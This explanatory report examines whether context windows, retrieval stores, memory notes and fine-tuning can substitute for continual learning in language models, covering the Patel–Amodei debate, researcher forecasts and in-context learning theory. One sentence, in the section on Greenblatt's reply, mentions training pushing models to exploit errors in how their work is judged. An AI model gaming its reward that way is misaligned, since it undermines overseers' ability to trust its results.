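# Can long context, retrieval and memory features replace continual learning in AI systems?

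## What continual learning is, and where a language model can keep what it learns

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a system goes into use, without loss of its earlier abilities. People do this all the time, but language models mostly do not, at least not by changing their weights, the billions of numbers that determine how they turn input into output. A developer adjusts the weights during training and then releases the model with them fixed. Anything the model learns after that must be kept outside the weights, in the text it is working on, a searchable collection of documents or a file of notes. People disagree about how far these can replace continual learning, and the debate intensified after June 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck on the way to general intelligence.

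Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant for its bookkeeping. On Monday the assistant records a year's software subscription, paid in advance, as an expense for that month alone. The accountant corrects it, explaining that a payment covering twelve months should be spread across all twelve. On Friday an annual insurance premium comes in. The assistant can apply Monday's correction to the premium only if the correction was kept somewhere, and there are four places it could be.

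### The context window

The correction starts out in the context window, which is all the text the model can take into account while it produces a reply. Software counts this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Context windows*, documentation from Claude's developer, Anthropic, the newer Claude models have room for a million tokens, and everything in a request counts toward that limit, including instructions, earlier messages, documents, tool descriptions and the reply. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

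The user only has to type the correction. The model then reads it through attention, the step in which it compares the current token with every earlier one and gives the most weight to the relevant ones. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the software stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in each attention layer. These lists make up the KV cache, which takes up a lot of memory. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, calculates that Qwen3 8B, a small open model, needs 144 kibibytes per token, or about 4.5 gibibytes for a text of 32,768 tokens. Each open session needs its own cache, although all users can share one copy of the weights.

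In-context learning is adapting to examples, facts or feedback in the context window while the weights stay fixed. It is much faster than any training run, since one sentence from the accountant may be enough for the model to get the next invoice right.

A correction held in the window is also short-lived. If the accountant closes the conversation on Monday evening and opens a new one on Friday, the model starts from the same weights and a window without the correction, and will probably treat the insurance premium as it treated the subscription. If the session stays open all week, the correction may instead be lost through compaction. When the window is nearly full, Anthropic's software holds back the user's next message, has the model summarise the conversation so far, replaces the history with the summary and carries on. The summary may or may not include the correction. The accountant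 can easily remove the correction on purpose by ending the session.

### A retrieval store

Suppose the firm saves Monday's conversation in a retrieval store, an external collection of texts that the system can search. Software splits each document into chunks and computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. On Friday the system searches the store using the new task as its query and copies the best matches into the context window. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes how developers can adjust the balance between matching by meaning and matching by keyword, and set a minimum score for results. Raising the minimum keeps out irrelevant chunks, but also some useful ones.

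The correction now helps only if the search finds it. A query about an insurance premium has to retrieve a remark about a software subscription, and the two texts may share hardly any words. Search by meaning is designed for such cases, and OpenAI's guide says it finds similar results "even when they match few or no keywords". But it may still miss the remark, because the two texts are connected by an accounting principle that neither necessarily mentions.

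A document stays in a store until someone deletes it or it expires. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* lets the developer set the expiry date. Stores that the software builds from files attached to a message expire by default seven days after last use, according to OpenAI's documentation. Deleting one document leaves the others unchanged, but the documents that nobody deletes are a harder problem. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 paper, describes how stale documents come to dominate the results and low-quality entries pile up as a store grows. It concludes that external memory needs an active way to forget.

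### A notes file

A persistent memory feature saves notes or past conversations and brings them into later sessions. In an example from Anthropic's tutorial, a user states a preference on Tuesday, the model writes it down, and on Thursday the software inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how memory works in Claude Code, a coding agent. Each session begins with a fresh context window. The user can write standing instructions in one file, and the model keeps its own notes, based on the user's corrections, in another. The harness is the software that runs the model's tools, manages its context and keeps its notes. At the start of every session, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's notes, whichever comes first. Longer files on particular topics stay on disk until the model opens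 them.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task. An agent that keeps no notes starts each episode from scratch. Besides recording preferences, some agents draw advice, procedures or working code from past episodes to use in later ones. A collection of this material is a lesson memory.

The wording of a note affects whether it helps with later tasks. "Spread the design-software subscription over twelve months" accurately records what happened on Monday but may not help with the insurance premium. "Spread any payment over the months it covers" would probably cover both. With a retrieval store, the system can wait until Friday to generalise, when it can still read the full conversation. With a notes file, it has to choose the wording on Monday, before anyone knows what Friday's task will be. Even a good note is only more text in the context window, and Anthropic warns that there is no guarantee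 of strict compliance and that if two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

How a user removes stored information depends on the product. Claude Code's notes are plain text files that the user can edit or delete. Removing a fact from ChatGPT takes more steps. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory that came from it, so the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat and any file or connected app that contains the fact. The option "Don't mention this again" does not delete the source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

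### The weights

None of this changes the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, changes its weights. The steps in OpenAI's guide are to collect a set of examples, upload it, run a training job and evaluate the result. To teach the model a single correction this way, someone has to write a set of examples from it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts in sequence and found that varied examples helped the models use a new fact on unseen questions more than repeating the same wording did.

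Once the correction is in the weights, the model can use it without looking it up. The correction affects every computation and takes up no room in the context window. It lasts until someone trains the model again or retires it. At OpenAI, for example, models that customers have fine-tuned stay available only until the company withdraws the base model. OpenAI is also winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Unlike a text note, changed weights cannot be moved to the successor model.

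Material is hardest to remove from the weights, because it isn't stored there as a separate entry that the firm can delete. The firm can return to an earlier copy of the weights and lose everything the model learned afterward, or it can train the model to undo the learning, which may also change other things the model does. Removal is easier if the firm put the new material into a small set of weights added to a frozen model, because it can detach them.

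Ordinary feedback does not change a model's weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, makes this point about telling a model in a chat that it did a good job. OpenAI may use chats from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on, so a later model may train on the accountant's correction along with other users' remarks, but this will not happen by Friday.

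Developers have a reason not to update a model's weights after every conversation: training on new data can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill. The same weights support many abilities, so adjusting them for a new task can overwrite what an old task needed. A bookkeeping assistant fine-tuned on prepaid costs might get worse at payroll, without anyone noticing until the next payday. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), the paper behind a benchmark for AI agents, dates the finding to 1989 work on neural networks.

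Continual learning involves a trade-off between stability and plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) defines stability as the ability to retain performance on earlier tasks and plasticity as the ability to learn from new data. If a model's weights never change, it is perfectly stable but learns nothing, and if they change freely with each correction, it learns quickly but retains little. Researchers have developed many methods to reduce this conflict, such as mixing old examples in with the new.

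The brain seems to store new memories quickly in the hippocampus, using groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, and to adjust the connections in the neocortex gradually. A language model's weights resemble the neocortex, and much of the dispute is over whether context and notes can fill the role of the hippocampus.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that the same trade-off remains when learning is stored outside the weights. A notes file fills up with contradictions if it takes in every correction, and goes out of date if it seldom changes.

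### What counts as continual learning

Some writers would say that only the fourth place involves learning. Transformer describes learning as, at its core, what happens when a model updates its weights. It compares a chatbot that consults saved conversations to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Anthropic's tutorial uses the same film to explain its memory feature, but not as a criticism. The older research supports the strict view. In the setting that *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes as widely studied, a model trains on one task after another and is then tested on all of them, so its weights necessarily change.

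Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes the broad view in a 2025 essay on very long contexts. It acknowledges in a note that some definitions require training on new data, but it leaves the mechanism open because its writers are interested in whether models can keep acting on new information they meet in context. Letta, which sells memory for agents and so has a commercial interest in the question, similarly argues that today's agents "are weights plus context".

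*Continual Learning Exam* fits both views into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system retains outside them, e for the experience available at step n, and U for the procedure that turns experience into a change. Monday's correction is part of e. Fine-tuning changes θ, while adding to a notes file or retrieval store changes only s. The classical definition covers changes in θ. The paper's definition for agents covers changes in θ, s or both, provided that the change is meant to improve performance on later tasks and preserves useful earlier abilities.

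Whether context and memory can replace continual learning depends on how learning is defined. If learning means changing the weights, they cannot replace it by definition. If retaining any information counts, they replace it trivially, since even a file that no one opens retains information. It seems better to require improvement and leave the mechanism open. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that persistent state gives an agent continuity but does not show that the agent has become more capable. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes, and applies the same tests to prompts, weight updates and compressed contexts.

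Besides its claim about what the term means, the strict camp has a substantive claim about what models can do. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning "likely" recombines representations the model already has, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. If so, a model could never learn some things from notes, however good they were. This is a conjecture that evidence could support or weaken. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* proposes a middle position, with in-context learning for rapid adaptation and weight updates for slower, stable changes.

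### Five tests of substitution

The basic way to measure learning is to have the assistant do Friday's work twice, once as a stateful system, which carries something over from earlier tasks, and once as a stateless system, which starts each task from the same blank condition. The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score. If the gain is zero, the assistant has kept a record but learned nothing from it. A positive gain on one Friday leaves five questions open.

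1. Does the learning last? Friday is an easy deadline, and next March is a harder one. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures this as backward transfer: take the accuracy on each earlier stage after the whole sequence is over, subtract the accuracy on that stage just after the system learned it, and average the differences. A negative number means forgetting. Weights forget by overwriting; a note can disappear in a summary or slide below line 200.

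2. Does it cover skill as well as fact? The rule about prepaid costs fits into a sentence. The accountant's sense of which invoices look wrong may not fit into any number of them. Epoch AI grants that there is "some truth" in the objection that text summaries lose tacit knowledge, and answers that far larger windows could hold a much richer record of how the work went.

3. Does it transfer to new cases? This is the step from the subscription to the insurance premium. The matching measure is forward transfer, the accuracy on a stage the system has not yet trained on, minus the accuracy of the original model on the same stage.

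4. Can it be revised? In April the firm decides to book anything under 500 dollars at once. The old rule now has to give way for small sums and hold for large ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* has a name for failing at this, "catastrophic memorizing", and tests for it with facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, alongside facts that did not. In a notes file the revision is one edited line, as long as no other note repeats the old rule.

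5. What does it cost as experience grows? One correction is cheap almost anywhere; several thousand are another matter. In the context window each one adds to the KV cache of every session that includes it. A notes file with a fixed loading limit has to shed something or leave it on disk. A retrieval store can grow for a long time, but the search has more to choose wrongly from. Weights stay the same size however much goes into them. The expense there lies in each round of training and, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out, in serving: if every customer has different weights, the provider loses the efficiency of running many customers' requests together on one shared copy.

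## The claim that continual learning is the main bottleneck, and the replies

Patel's case for continual learning grew out of his attempts to use language models in his own business. In a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small production tools that tidied automatic transcripts, picked out clips to post and helped him draft essays. These short, text-in, text-out tasks should suit a language model well, but he rated the results five out of ten. His main complaint was that the models did not get better with practice, and he went on hiring people for the work.

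### Patel's argument

The essay is informal, but its argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A user cannot teach a model in this way. All the user can do is rewrite the prompt. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, would need a custom-built practice environment for each part of the job.
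3. A model does pick things up within a session, but it loses them when the session ends, and a written summary preserves too little.
4. A model can therefore do many parts of a job passably and still be unable to hold the job.

Patel concludes that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He was answering Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had said on the podcast that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on office tasks to automate them within five years. Patel agrees that many tasks would be automated, but he thinks most of the jobs would remain because they depend so much on what workers learn while doing them. He doesn't show a calculation for the 25%, so it is best read as a rough indication of how much he thinks the lack of continual learning matters.

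Patel illustrates the trouble with prompts by describing a saxophone lesson. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In his hypothetical, the teacher would send each student away at the first mistake and give notes on what went wrong to the next student, who would have to play Charlie Parker without practice. Patel says nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. The analogy is persuasive partly because playing an instrument is a physical skill, which is hard to teach through text. A rule about prepaid insurance is much easier to write down. Most office jobs require both kinds of knowledge, and Patel does not estimate the proportions.

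Patel also expects compaction to be brittle outside software engineering, because much of what workers in other fields know is tacit. Even in software, he found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

He put even odds on AI being able, by 2032, to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does while doing it. His example was a video editor who after six months understands the channel, its audience and his preferences. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to current models, but he noted that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. He also expected continuous learning to have an enormous effect once it worked, since copies of a model doing different jobs could pool what they learned.

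### The essay of December 2025

Six months later, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) turned from his own experience to the behaviour of AI companies. He pointed to a supply chain of firms that build practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this advance training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job. If they won't, he argued, then artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, is not close.

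An obvious objection is that training a skill once is more efficient than having every customer's copy learn it again. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel argues that no one would find it worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, whereas a human worker needs no such pipeline.

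A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site raised a third possibility, that practice in enough different environments might itself teach a model how to learn. The reader proposed testing whether models trained on more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after release, without further training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument to Patel in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that Anthropic isn't trying to cover every skill, but wants enough variety for the model to generalise, as happened with text when developers moved from training GPT-1 on a narrow set of fiction to training GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web. A company that believed this would also buy practice environments, so spending on them is weak evidence for Patel's view.

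The December essay also predicts gradual progress. Patel expected some lab to release a feature in 2026 that it would call continual learning. He thought it would be a real advance, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He compared this to in-context learning, which proved powerful in GPT-3 in 2020 and which researchers have been improving since. He expected rivals to copy the first success quickly. He also expected diminishing returns from experience, because the first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a great deal, while the millionth might see little that was new.

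### Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever

Between the two essays, Patel interviewed three prominent researchers. All three thought language models lack something important in how they learn, but they disagreed with Patel and with one another about what it is.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, spoke to Patel in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*). Patel thinks developers could build on language models by adding learning from experience, but Sutton thinks language models are the wrong foundation. He argues that a learner needs a goal, because without one it cannot judge from its experience whether an action was right. He says a language model learns to predict what a person would say and does not change when something unexpected happens in the world. Patel objected that models do correct their own mistakes within a session, for example halfway through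 a maths problem. Sutton replied that they still make no real prediction about how the world will respond to them.

Sutton agrees with Patel that no one can prepare an agent for everything. He calls this the big world hypothesis, meaning that the world is so large that an agent has to learn the peculiarities of its own job and colleagues as it goes. When Patel asked how an agent would hold on to all the context of a job, Sutton answered that in a continual learner it "just goes into the weights". On that view, better notes would be a workaround at most. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience, so he has a commercial interest in his current claims about language models and forgetting. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he now describes language models as roughly a quarter of intelligence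 and catastrophic forgetting as "totally curable".

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, saw the lack of continual learning as one of several deficits in agents. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents also lacked intelligence, could not handle enough kinds of media and were poor at operating a computer. He guessed that fixing all of this would take about a decade, and said he based that on intuition formed over some fifteen years in the field.

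Karpathy thought the missing piece was something like sleep. In his account, people build up context during the day, and the brain distils some of it into lasting form overnight. A model with an equivalent stage would review what had happened, generate practice material from it and train on that, perhaps changing only a small set of extra weights for each user. He also expected very long context windows. He compared text in the window to working memory, and knowledge in the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago. By Patel's figures, the weights of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, store about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while the KV cache grows by about 320 kilobytes per token in context, some 35 million times as much. This ratio measures storage rather than learning, but it fits Karpathy's observation that a model answers questions about a book much better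 when the chapter is in its context window.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, was closest to Patel on the importance of learning at work. The Decoder reports his remark that "A human being is not an AGI", since people lack enormous amounts of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He would like to build something like a superintelligent 15-year-old who is eager to start. But his main complaint, which he made to Patel (2025) in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". If that is the problem, storing corrections will not be enough, because the bookkeeping assistant could reread the accountant's correction on Friday and still get the insurance premium wrong.

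### Whether prompts are the only way to teach

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, answered the June essay point by point and attributed much of Patel's trouble to a lack of technique. Patel had described drafting an essay with a model whose first suggestions were all bad. The suggestions became good about four paragraphs in, after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed the model the result. Mowshowitz replied that Patel should collect examples of such rewriting and load them at the start of every session.

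The reply seems right for this task. If a few rewritten paragraphs were enough to convey Patel's style, then he lost only text when the session ended, and he could have saved it. It is less clear what he should save from an editor's first six months, because much of what the editor learned was never written down.

Mowshowitz similarly suggested protecting the optimisation that Claude Code kept undoing by writing the reason for it in a code comment, where the model would see it before changing anything. He admitted that he didn't yet know whether this worked. He also pointed out that someone teaching a model has advantages that Patel's saxophone teacher lacks. They can send in the identical student as often as necessary, supply hundreds of thousands of words of notes, and write software for whatever the student cannot do. Mowshowitz was confident that, with enough work, he could program a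 robot to play the saxophone. That would produce the music without showing that anyone had learned from notes, so it supports the weaker claim that firms can often get the work done some other way.

He also thought Patel was comparing unequal investments. Many employees cost more than they bring in during their first years, and an American doctor needs college, four years of medical school and a subsidised residency. Hardly anyone has put that much effort into preparing an AI for one job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more specific version of this point in his reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting tasks, and that companies just hadn't made this into an easy-to-use feature.

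### Whether the gap is one of kind or degree

Greenblatt accepted a good deal of the essay, including the doubt that models could automate most office work without further progress. He rejected the claim that reinforcement learning is a fundamentally different process from the way people learn. His guess is that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either because a colleague said so or because they looked at the result, and then adjusting. A model could train on the same signals. It would do worse than a person at present for two reasons:

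- It is worse at judging its own work, especially when training pushes it to exploit any error in the judgement.
- It has poor sample efficiency, meaning that it learns less from each example.

Both are matters of degree, and Greenblatt said that both were improving. If he is right, continual learning could come from steady improvement of existing methods, without the new architecture that Sutton wants. Those methods may still need to improve a great deal. Amodei told Patel that it is a genuine puzzle that models train on trillions of tokens while people never see trillions of words. The accountant in the bookkeeping example gives only one correction, so a method that needs a thousand would not help her.

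Greenblatt also questioned whether learning on the job was what held models back in most work. He wrote that in software engineering, the models of mid-2025 could not match a person given three hours for the task, usually because they were bad agents or confused. A person doesn't learn much about a job in three hours, so better memory would not have closed that gap.

### Whether AI has to learn as people do

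A model that can't hold an editor's job may still displace editors if firms can divide the work differently. Mowshowitz argued that people would build around what models do well rather than give up because models didn't fit "human-shaped holes". Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, went further, calling continual learning a "nerd snipe" in a passage quoted by Transformer. The term means a puzzle that captures researchers' attention whether or not anyone needs the answer. Lambert predicted that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

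Mowshowitz's claim is about economics and mainly casts doubt on the 25% figure. Lambert's is a prediction about models, and in the quoted passage he offers little support for it beyond the record of scaling so far. Herbie Bradley, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said, however, that most researchers he knew considered continual learning a big problem that had to be solved before AGI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with Patel about nearly everything except the date. In a comment on the June essay, he gave even odds of flexible learning by the end of 2028. He expects AI to outperform the best human programmers by about then, which would speed up AI research so much that an advance otherwise due in 2032 could come that year instead. In his scenario, developers first fine-tune the AI on data from the job, weekly and later daily, then replace this crude method with something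 better within months.

Patel addressed this argument in December. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover an algorithm that people had sought for most of a century. His doubt is strongest if the discovery requires judgement that researchers acquire over years. Kokotajlo's argument requires less of an automated researcher, though. If progress comes mainly from writing code, running many experiments and keeping what works, a system could contribute a great deal even if it started each session afresh.

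### The codebase argument

In the February 2026 interview, Amodei made the most direct argument that context can replace learning on the job. Patel had asked when an AI would match a video editor who had been in the job for six months, and Amodei answered with the example of programming. He said that the model's unfamiliarity with the company's code is not high on the list of complaints from Claude Code users, and that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves.

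Patel answered that programming is a special case, because the codebase serves as an "external scaffold of memory". He did not know how many other jobs had one. Amodei took this as support for his own position. On his view, a new programmer might need six months to understand a codebase, and if a model can get the same understanding by reading the code into its context window, the context window has replaced those six months of learning.

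Amodei's argument does show that part of learning on the job is taking in information that is already written down, and reading can replace that part. Patel's reply limits this result, since most workplaces keep a much poorer record than a codebase. A codebase contains the product, often with its earlier versions and with tests that show whether a change has broken something. No file records why an editor cut one joke and kept another. Amodei suggested that a model doing the editor's job could study previous interviews, past edits and the audience's reactions online, and ask Patel and his staff questions. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model can recover tacit knowledge from this kind of evidence.

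Even in programming, having the code was not always enough. The code contained Patel's lost optimisation but not the reason for it. Karpathy had a different problem when he built nanochat, a small chatbot system of about 8,000 lines. He had written his own routine to synchronise eight processors during training, and the coding agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component. By his account, the models relied too heavily on the usual way of doing things, which they had learned from the internet. A longer context window would not by itself have helped, because the relevant information was already in the files. He was describing models from autumn 2025, and newer ones may cope better.

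Amodei described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and estimated that a million-token window holds days or weeks of human reading. He thought in-context learning and broad training together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and were certainly enough for trillions of dollars in revenue. He said Anthropic was also working on continual learning, with longer contexts as one of its approaches.

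### How much users' reports can establish

Patel and Amodei were each describing their own workplace, and the two workplaces do different work, so both reports may be accurate. The reports are useful because they identify an obstacle that a benchmark of self-contained tasks would miss, but neither measures how large it is. Patel rated the models five out of ten in June 2025 and perhaps seven for choosing clips in February 2026, yet he was still hiring people. These ratings are loose, and he did not compare the same model with and without his saved corrections. His experience therefore cannot show whether the models lacked memory or editorial taste.

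People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. Patel reminded Amodei of a trial in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI while their output fell. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, and pointed to the pace of its model releases. He has a product to sell, and so do many of the people who stress the lack of continual learning. For example, the founders of Engram, a start-up that works on memory and continual learning, say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that the bottleneck is no longer really raw intelligence but understanding new and changing contexts.

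### The forecasts

Anthropic's researchers have been the most optimistic in public. Transformer quotes Amodei as saying in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Falls due | Reported in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person | 2032 | Dwarkesh Podcast |
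| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Even odds of flexible learning on the job | End of 2028 | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee or intern, continual learning included | About 2035 | Patel's interview |
| Patel | December 2025 | A lab releases something that it calls continual learning | End of 2026 | Patel's essay |
| Patel | December 2025 | Continual learning may reach human level | Roughly 2031 to 2036 | Patel's essay |
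| Douglas | By January 2026 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | Transformer |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A good chance that a single model can learn on the job | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Patel's interview |
| Amodei | February 2026 | About even odds of an AI as good as a video editor with six months' experience | Early 2027 to early 2029 | Patel's interview |

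As of October 2026, none of these deadlines has passed. Douglas's forecast has less than three months to run, and its wording is ambiguous. Claude Code, his company's product, still stores lessons in notes, which could count as a partial success on the broad definition of continual learning but not on the strict one. The forecasts are also for different abilities. Patel's 2032 date is for an AI that can learn any white-collar job, whereas Amodei was asked about one video editor. Patel also gave even odds on 2028 for an AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish. Mowshowitz said he would be inclined to bet against both of Patel's forecasts, as he expected both abilities to come sooner.

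## Theory: what a model with fixed weights can learn from its context

Amodei's case for context depends on how much a model can learn by reading while its weights stay fixed. Theorists have proposed several accounts of how this learning works, mostly by studying models far smaller than any a company would use. These accounts imply different limits on how much a model can learn this way.

### A learning step inside an attention layer

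Developers train models by gradient descent. They measure the model's error on some examples, calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it, and move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can carry out such a step on the examples in its context without changing its own weights.

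Suppose the task is to find the slope w in the rule y = w·x from two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The true slope is 2. The learner starts from w = 0 and measures its error as half the average squared gap between its predictions and the answers. With N examples and a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes the slope by

Δw = (η/N) · Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) · xᵢ

With a rate of 0.2, the first step adds 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1.0. A slope of 1.0 predicts 1 and 2, which are 1 and 2 below the targets. The second step therefore adds 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) = 0.5, which brings the slope to 1.5. Each further step halves the remaining error.

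After the first step, the prediction for a new input, the query, is the slope times the query:

prediction = (η/N) · Σ yᵢ · (xᵢ · query)

For a query of 3, this gives 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3.0. A simple attention layer computes the same sum without storing the slope of 1.0 anywhere. For each example, it multiplies the query by the key, here xᵢ, to measure how well they match, and multiplies the result by the value, here yᵢ. It then adds up the results for all the examples. The layer's fixed weights only have to pick out x as the key and y as the value, and scale the total by η/N.

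A second layer can take the second step. The first layer also subtracts from each example's answer the part that a slope of 1.0 explains, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) become (1, 1) and (2, 2). The second layer repeats the computation on these remainders, which adds 1.5 to the prediction for 3 and brings it to 4.5, the value that a slope of 1.5 would give. A model with more layers can take more steps.

That shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a one-layer model on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples, and scored only its final prediction. Its predictions closely matched those of gradient descent, and after a simple rescaling its weights agreed with the ones the researchers had worked out by hand. They also applied the layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for a single use. The results soon diverged,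 but when the researchers reduced each update to three quarters of its size, the error kept falling as it did for gradient descent.

These models used linear attention, which leaves out softmax, the operation that turns match scores into positive shares adding up to one. Models with softmax still learned well but matched the construction less closely. The researchers also packed each x and its y into a single token. When they put x and y in separate tokens, a two-layer model achieved only one step of gradient descent, apparently because the first layer was pairing each x with its y. Training also took about ten times as long.

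*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) strengthens the linear result by proving the claim in its title for the same kind of single linear layer. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) extends the correspondence to a softmax layer by treating the layer's output as the prediction of a separate model trained on transformed inputs. It also notes that the regression constructions need weights of a rather specific form. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and none of these results establishes that a full-size language model runs gradient descent on its prompt.

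### Choosing among tasks met in training

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that a model handles examples in a prompt as it handles its training text, by inferring which pattern the text follows. They call this pattern a concept. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model has to infer that pattern to predict the next word well. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish". The examples indicate that the answer should be a nationality, but they don't teach the model anything about Curie.

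In Bayesian terms, the model averages over every concept that might be at work, weighting each by how probable the prompt makes it:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

A few examples can be enough to tell which concept applies. If two concepts are equally likely at the start and each example is four times as likely under the first, five independent examples raise the odds in favor of the first to 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1.

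Xie and colleagues proved that predictions become as good as possible as examples accumulate, provided each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. The proof assumes that:

- training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators that move between unseen states;
- the model has fitted this training distribution exactly;
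- the concept behind the prompt is already among those in the training distribution.

The last assumption matters most for continual learning, because a model that learns this way selects an existing concept and never forms a new one. Accounting texts contain many rules for spreading prepaid costs, so one correction may be enough for the model to select the right rule. But the theorem gives no guarantee for a practice that no training text resembles. Theorists have since relaxed other parts of the set-up. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports an upper bound on error of log(N)/τ for one kind of mixture, where N is the number of components and τ is the length of the context. The bound falls as the context grows and rises only slowly with N, but the set of components is still fixed.

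Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which Min and colleagues replaced the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones and found that performance did not drop dramatically. This suggests that the examples mainly helped the models retrieve an ability they already had. But Wei and colleagues found that the result depends on model size, and that larger models do start to learn from switched labels. Raventós and colleagues linked genuine in-context learning to the diversity of the training data, which fits the suggestion that practice in enough environments might teach a model how to learn.

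Falck and colleagues (2024) tested the Bayesian account more directly, according to *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models in place of expert judgement. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's forecast should not drift on average as the Bayesian imagines more data arriving, because the forecast should already include any expected change. This is called the martingale property, and they found that language models violate it. Real models therefore do not do exact Bayesian inference, though they may do something roughly like selection.

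### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues describe in-context learning as an implicit change to the weights. Each block of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network. Call the first weights of that network W. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for the current token x alone, and A(C, x) its output when the context C is present. The block gives exactly the same result without the context if W changes by

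ΔW = W·(A(C, x) − A(x)) · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

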